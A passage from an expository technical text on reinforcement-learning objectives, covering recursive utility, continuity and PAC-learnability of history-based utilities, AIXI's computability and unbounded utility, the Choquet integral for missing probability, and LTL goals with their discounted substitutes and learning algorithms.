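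A better future always raises the value of the present, so a plan that is best now stays best later, and the agent is time consistent without having to remember past consumption. But it cares about when it learns things. Suppose that consumption is 4 at steps 0 and 1, and that a coin flip determines whether the future from step 2 on is worth 1 or 9. With $\alpha=2$, the plan is worth about 3.65 if the agent sees the result at step 1 and 3.37 if it sees it only at step 2, so the agent would give up some consumption to see the result earlier, even though it cannot act on it.

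The nested recursion for the maximum has the same property. In the example with a first reward of 6, it values the gamble on 12 or 0 at 9 if the agent learns the outcome before receiving the 6, and at 6 otherwise. The expected maximum is 9 in both cases.

If rewards depend only on past and present consumption, their expected sum is the same for any two plans that lead to the same consumption streams with the same probabilities. The early and late coin tosses are two such plans, but recursive utility values them differently. Adding past consumption to the state therefore cannot turn recursive utility into an expected sum, although adding the record $y$ did this for the maximum.

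It is also harder here to establish that a solution exists and is unique. *Recursive Utility with Investment Gains and Losses* (2021) points out that neither is guaranteed over an infinite horizon, because the recursion has no final value to start from. For example, with $\rho=2$, $\beta=½$ and constant consumption of 1, the equation becomes $V=2V/(1+V)$, which both $V=1$ and $V=0$ solve. In the second solution, the value in each period is zero because the value in the next period is zero.

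Economists have therefore looked for conditions other than contraction. *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences* (2018) proves optimality results using monotonicity and convexity instead. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities* (2017) finds conditions that cannot be weakened for the models it covers. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) extends the theory to consumption without an upper limit and proves uniqueness, previously an open question, for one widely studied model of aversion to unknown probabilities. But when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is exactly 1, several solutions of the kind it studies may coexist. If they do, the recursion alone does not determine a stream's value, and the modeller has to specify which solution is meant.

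## Utility assigned to whole histories

All the rules so far start from rewards. A more general proposal assigns a number, the utility, directly to each infinite history, which is the complete sequence of what the agent observes and does. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The discounted sum, the average and the maximum reward are special cases, as are goals that a history either meets (utility 1) or fails (utility 0).

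The proposal alone rules out very little. An agent at the starting state could assign utilities of 4 to D, 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C without inconsistency. Researchers therefore ask which utility functions have a best policy, and which ones an agent can learn to maximize.

### Continuity

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a condition on the utility function $u$ under which an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy. The condition is continuity. A utility function is continuous if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, there is a horizon $H$ such that

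$$|u(h)-u(h')|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{whenever } h \text{ and } h' \text{ agree for the first } H \text{ steps}$$

Events far enough ahead can then change the utility only slightly. (Strictly, this is uniform continuity, but the two are equivalent if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step.)

A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two histories that agree for the first $H$ steps differ in value by at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is below 0.1 for $H \geq 44$.

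The average is not continuous. Two histories can agree for a billion steps, after which one gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, so their averages are 1 and 0. The goal of visiting a charging station infinitely often is discontinuous for the same reason. A robot that has visited the station a million times may never go back, and one that has stayed away for a million steps may visit it regularly from then on, so every finite record is compatible with both success and failure. The goal of reaching the station at least once isn't continuous either, because a finite record can prove success but not failure.

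Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that a continuous utility function guarantees an optimal policy when the sets of possible actions and observations are finite. Without continuity there may be no optimal policy, as in the waiting problem, where switching at step $k$ earns $1-1/k$ and never switching earns 0. For the first 999,999 steps, an agent that switches at step 1,000,000 has the same history as one that never switches, but the first gets a utility of almost 1 and the second gets 0.

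Continuity requires some impatience. Diamond's example of a single reward that arrives later and later applies here too, so a continuous utility cannot both value the reward and be indifferent to when it arrives. Frank_R, a forum commenter who gives a proof for the discounted sum, notes that this makes continuity an awkward condition for studying agents that care about the distant future without discounting it.

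Yang and colleagues prove that every continuous utility is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable. This means that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can be found, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from a number of samples that depends only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove this by cutting the task off at a suitable horizon and applying an existing algorithm for finite tasks. Some discontinuous utilities are also PAC-learnable.

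### AIXI and unbounded utility

AIXI is an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. It updates these weights from its observations and chooses actions that maximize its expected discounted reward. No program can compute AIXI's behaviour exactly. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by contradiction. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program could run it and withhold all rewards until the agent deviated from that policy. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from following its policy. It would still give this environment some weight, so deviating would have a higher expected reward. AIXI would then deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

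An agent with such a broad prior has trouble if its utility has no upper limit. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, makes three assumptions:

- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- Every computable environment has a positive prior probability, and a program can compute a positive lower bound on this probability from the environment's code.
- A finite sequence of perceptions can guarantee an arbitrarily high utility, and a program can compute such guarantees.

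For example, the utility might be the number of the step at which a signal first appears, or 0 if it never does. A first signal at step 1,000 then guarantees a utility of 1,000. De Blanc proved that under these assumptions the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is always undefined.

The proof compares how fast utilities can grow with how fast probabilities can shrink:

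1. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ computer programs outputs. This function grows so fast that it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.
2. For each program that outputs a number, construct an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and then shows it perceptions worth at least that number.
3. A program can compute a lower bound on the probability of each of these environments. The reciprocal of that bound is a computable function, so $B$ exceeds it infinitely often.
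4. Infinitely many environments therefore have a utility times probability of at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

Short programs can describe enormous numbers. If a program for $10^{10^{100}}$ takes 200 bits, its environment might have a probability of $2^{-200}$, or about $10^{-60}$, and multiplying such a large utility by that probability hardly reduces it. Penalizing long programs more heavily doesn't help, as long as a program can compute the penalty. These environments also give the agent the same perceptions whatever it does, so they affect the expected utility of every policy, and the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies.

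De Blanc considers four ways to avoid this problem. The simplest is a bounded utility, which guarantees a finite expectation. AIXI's discounted sum is already bounded, and so is any continuous utility if there are finitely many possible actions and observations. For such a utility, there is a horizon $H$ after which events can change the utility by at most 1. Since there are only finitely many histories of length $H$, the utility is bounded.

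A bound changes the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the signal's utility is $n/(n+100)$ instead of $n$. The agent then prefers a certain signal at step 100, worth 0.5, to a 50% chance of a signal at a later step, however late, and no signal otherwise. The 100 is arbitrary, but something has to determine where the utility levels off.

Another option is to consider fewer environments. But an agent that gives the true environment a probability of 0 can never learn that it is true. An uncomputable utility can also avoid the problem. De Blanc's example is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's perceptions, which is unbounded but has a finite expectation. Utility could also depend on the world itself instead of the agent's perceptions. The theorem would then no longer apply directly, but de Blanc suspects that the argument could be extended to some of these utilities.

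### Probabilities that add up to less than 1

Even with a bounded utility, AIXI's expectations are not fully defined. Some programs in its prior produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so AIXI cannot leave them out. After some histories, the probabilities of the possible next observations therefore add up to less than 1.

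On one reading, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies and the history ends. The designer must then assign utilities to finite histories as well, usually the discounted sum of the rewards so far. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of dying. They propose reading it instead as ignorance, meaning that the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions and anything might happen next.

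Under this reading, many probability distributions are possible, because the missing probability could go to any continuation. The Choquet integral gives the expected utility under the worst of them. For a utility that is never negative, it equals

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

where $\nu(u\ge b)$ is the probability that the agent can be sure of for a utility of at least $b$. Suppose its hypotheses give probability 0.5 to a history worth 10 and 0.3 to a history worth 4, and that 0.2 is missing. No history is worth less than 1. The agent is certain of at least 1, has a probability of 0.8 of at least 4, and has a probability of 0.5 of 10. The integral is therefore 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.4. Assigning the missing 0.2 to a history worth 1 gives the same result, since 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.4.

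The choice of reading can reverse a decision. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action always pays 1, while a risky action pays 2 but has a 50% chance of producing no further observation, including that step's reward. The weights of successive rewards are ½, ¼, ⅛, … Always playing safe is worth 1. Let $V$ be the value of always taking the risk:

- If missing probability means death, $V=\tfrac12\big(1+\tfrac12V\big)+\tfrac12\times0$, so $V=\tfrac23$.
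- If it means ignorance, the worst continuation pays 1 forever, because no reward is lower than 1. Then $V=\tfrac12\big(1+\tfrac12V\big)+\tfrac12\times1$, so $V=\tfrac43$.

The first agent chooses the safe action and the second chooses the risky one. A third approach, due to Ray Solomonoff, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The risky action then appears certain to yield 2, and $V=2$.

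If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the Choquet value equals the value under the death reading. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards therefore lowers the Choquet value of taking the risk from 4/3 to 2/3, even though the addition seems irrelevant because neither action ever gives a reward of 0.

The two readings also differ when rewards are negative. If every reward is −1, an agent that treats missing probability as death prefers to die as soon as possible to stop the losses. An agent that assumes the worst has nothing to gain, since it expects −1 forever either way. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

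The Choquet integral has a computational advantage. Under mild conditions on the utility, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below with estimates that never fall. As the program runs longer, it finds more observations that the agent's hypotheses predict, so some missing probability moves from the worst continuation to one at least as good. Under the death reading, discovering that a history continues can lower its value if later rewards are negative, so such an approximation may not exist. The advantage is modest because a near-optimal version of AIXI needs only estimates that converge, even if they sometimes fall.

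### What AIXI requires of discounting

Leike and Hutter attach discount weights to dates, as in the time-consistent scheme described earlier. The weights must be nonnegative and have a finite sum, and a program must be able to approximate each one from below. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their results allow the weights to increase over time, while Hutter's theorem about averages does not. A fixed lifetime of $m$ steps also meets these conditions, with a weight of 1 for each step up to $m$ and 0 afterwards.

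These conditions make the discounted sum continuous, because the total weight after step $H$ tends to 0. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition is broader, since it covers utilities that are not sums, such as the discounted maximum. But neither condition limits the horizon to a practical length. With near-harmonic weights, the total weight after step $k$ is about $1/\ln k$, so ignoring later rewards changes the value by less than 0.01 only when $k$ is above about $10^{43}$.

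Missing probability also matters here. Hutter's original definition computes the expected reward up to step $m$ over the histories still running at step $m$, then lets $m$ grow, so it counts only rewards from histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. Under this definition the agent chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's recursive definition counts every reward when it arrives, so the agent chooses the first.

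The recursive definition also makes the agent easier to compute. For any tolerance, a program can approximate a near-optimal policy for an infinite horizon by revising its answers until they stop changing, although nobody can tell when they have. With the original definition, this method works for a fixed lifetime but can fail for an infinite horizon. Finding an exactly optimal policy is harder under both definitions, because the agent must determine whether two actions have the same value.

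### Goals in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for goals that a history either meets or fails. Computer scientists first used it to specify how systems should behave. Its operators include G for "always" and F for "eventually". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write the pole-balancing task as G *up*, which means the pole never falls. F G *up* means the pole eventually stays up for good, however often it falls before then. The agent maximizes the probability of meeting the goal.

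On the four streams, with $r$ for the current reward, such goals give these results:

| Goal | Formula | Streams that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is never below 1 | G ($r\ge1$) | A, D |
| The reward is at least 3 at some step | F ($r\ge3$) | A, C |
| The reward is 2 infinitely often | G F ($r=2$) | B, C, D |

Only stream D meets both the first and the third goal. Each goal divides the streams into two groups, with all streams in a group tied.

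Some of these goals require memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le et al., 2024) describes a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its one visit, the car drives the same loop forever as a car that never visits. If rewards depend only on the latest transition, both cars have the same average reward, so no such reward function can express the goal. A reward machine, which adds a small memory, can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

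Le and colleagues prove that this works for all LTL goals and for the broader class of ω-regular goals. The reward machine tracks progress towards the goal and rewards the agent for settling into a part of the environment where it can meet the goal forever. But a robot whose goal is to visit a charging station infinitely often could stay in the right room and never go near the charger. The reward machine therefore selects one action for each state, so that following these actions keeps the robot returning to the charger, and gives the full average reward only if the robot eventually sticks to them.

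### The cost of a discounted substitute

Average-reward problems are harder to learn than discounted ones, so designers often discount temporal-logic goals. The usual substitute for "eventually reach the target" gives a reward of $\gamma^k$ if the agent first reaches the target at step $k$. Suppose a rescue robot can take a short route or a safe route to a victim. The short route reaches the victim at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck, while the safe route always arrives at step 20. The safe route is better for the original goal because it always reaches the victim. A robot maximizing the discounted reward takes it only if $\gamma^{20}>0.9\gamma$, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.9945. If the safe route takes 200 steps, $\gamma$ must be above about 0.9995.

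For any value the designer chooses, some environment requires a higher one. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem extends beyond this reward. If the transition probabilities are unknown, no general method can convert goals of reaching a target or staying safe into discounted rewards whose nearly optimal policies are also nearly optimal for the goal.

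*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a 2026 thesis, proposes a substitute that combines rewards and discounting more flexibly, because earlier ones did little to encourage exploration. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) object that an earlier family of translations is correct only beyond a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Choosing a discount factor above an unknown Blackwell threshold poses the same difficulty.

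### What an agent can learn about endless goals

Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether a history meets it. Such goals include "reach the target within 100 steps" but not "eventually reach the target."

They explain the difficulty with two environments. In each, an agent has two buttons. Each press of one button leads to the target with probability $p$, and each press of the other leads to a dead end with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. The second environment swaps the buttons. Pressing the correct button forever succeeds with certainty, and pressing the wrong one forever always fails. After $N$ presses, the probability of having seen any effect is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million, 1,000 presses have only about a 0.1% chance of producing any effect,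 and without one the agent has to guess which button is correct. For any number of presses fixed in advance, a small enough $p$ makes the agent unlikely to learn which button is correct.

Discounting removes the difficulty by making the mistake unimportant. At $\gamma=0.99$, the right button is worth only about 0.0001 in this environment, so an agent that guesses wrong loses almost no discounted value, even though it will never reach the target.

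Knowing more about the environment also helps. If the agent knows that $p$ is at least 0.01, 299 presses are enough to see an effect with a probability of at least 95%. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) shows that a PAC algorithm can cover all ω-regular goals if it is given one additional parameter of the environment. Designers seldom know such a parameter in advance.

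Without extra knowledge, an agent can still learn the best policy in the limit. Le and colleagues gave the first proof for all LTL goals, by solving a sequence of discounted problems with $\gamma$ approaching 1. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that this does not show when a good policy will appear. Their algorithm, for goals of reaching a target, works in stages. At stage $k$ it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below $2^{-k}$. If this assumption is right, the algorithm collects enough data to find a policy within $2^{-k}$ of the best with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.

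Suppose the smallest transition probability is 0.001 and the best policy is 0.0001 better than the best suboptimal stationary deterministic one. The guess is right from stage 10 on, and from stage 14 on the permitted error is smaller than the gap, so a successful stage finds an exactly optimal policy. The probability that any stage from 14 onwards fails is at most $2^{-13}$, or about 0.01%. With probability 1, only finitely many stages fail. But the agent knows neither the smallest transition probability nor the gap, so it cannot tell that stage 14 is late enough, much as HOPE could not tell when it had found a Blackwell-optimal policy.

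Palasamudram and colleagues store an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. Chang and Bansal's algorithm, Quasar, needs only one value and one visit count for each state-action pair. It is ordinary Q-learning without a discount factor. It fixes the value of the target at 1 and of every dead end at 0, and moves the other estimates towards the value of the state the agent reaches next.

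Undiscounted updates usually lack the contraction that makes Q-learning converge. Quasar recovers one by assuming that every policy eventually reaches the target or a dead end. Let $w(s)$ be the longest expected time to reach either from state $s$, under any policy. Each step uses up one unit of this time, so the expected $w$ of the next state is at most $w(s)-1$. If we measure errors relative to $w$, each full update multiplies the largest error by at most $1-1/w_{\max}$, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest value of $w$. When $w_{\max}$ is 20 steps, this factor is 0.95, the same as with a discount factor of 0.95, but the objective stays undiscounted. The agent does not need to know $w$.

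Chang and Bansal also tested a version that stores each episode and updates its steps in reverse order, so that a success immediately affects the starting state's estimated value. On a standard set of benchmarks, it found the optimal value every time, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method.

The assumption excludes any environment in which the agent can postpone the end forever. In theory, merging each region where the agent could stay forever into a single state removes this restriction. But the learner must first find these regions, and a region that looks closed may have an exit with a probability of one in a million. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) identifies this as a fundamental difficulty in learning to visit states infinitely often, and one that does not arise in learning to maximize the average reward.
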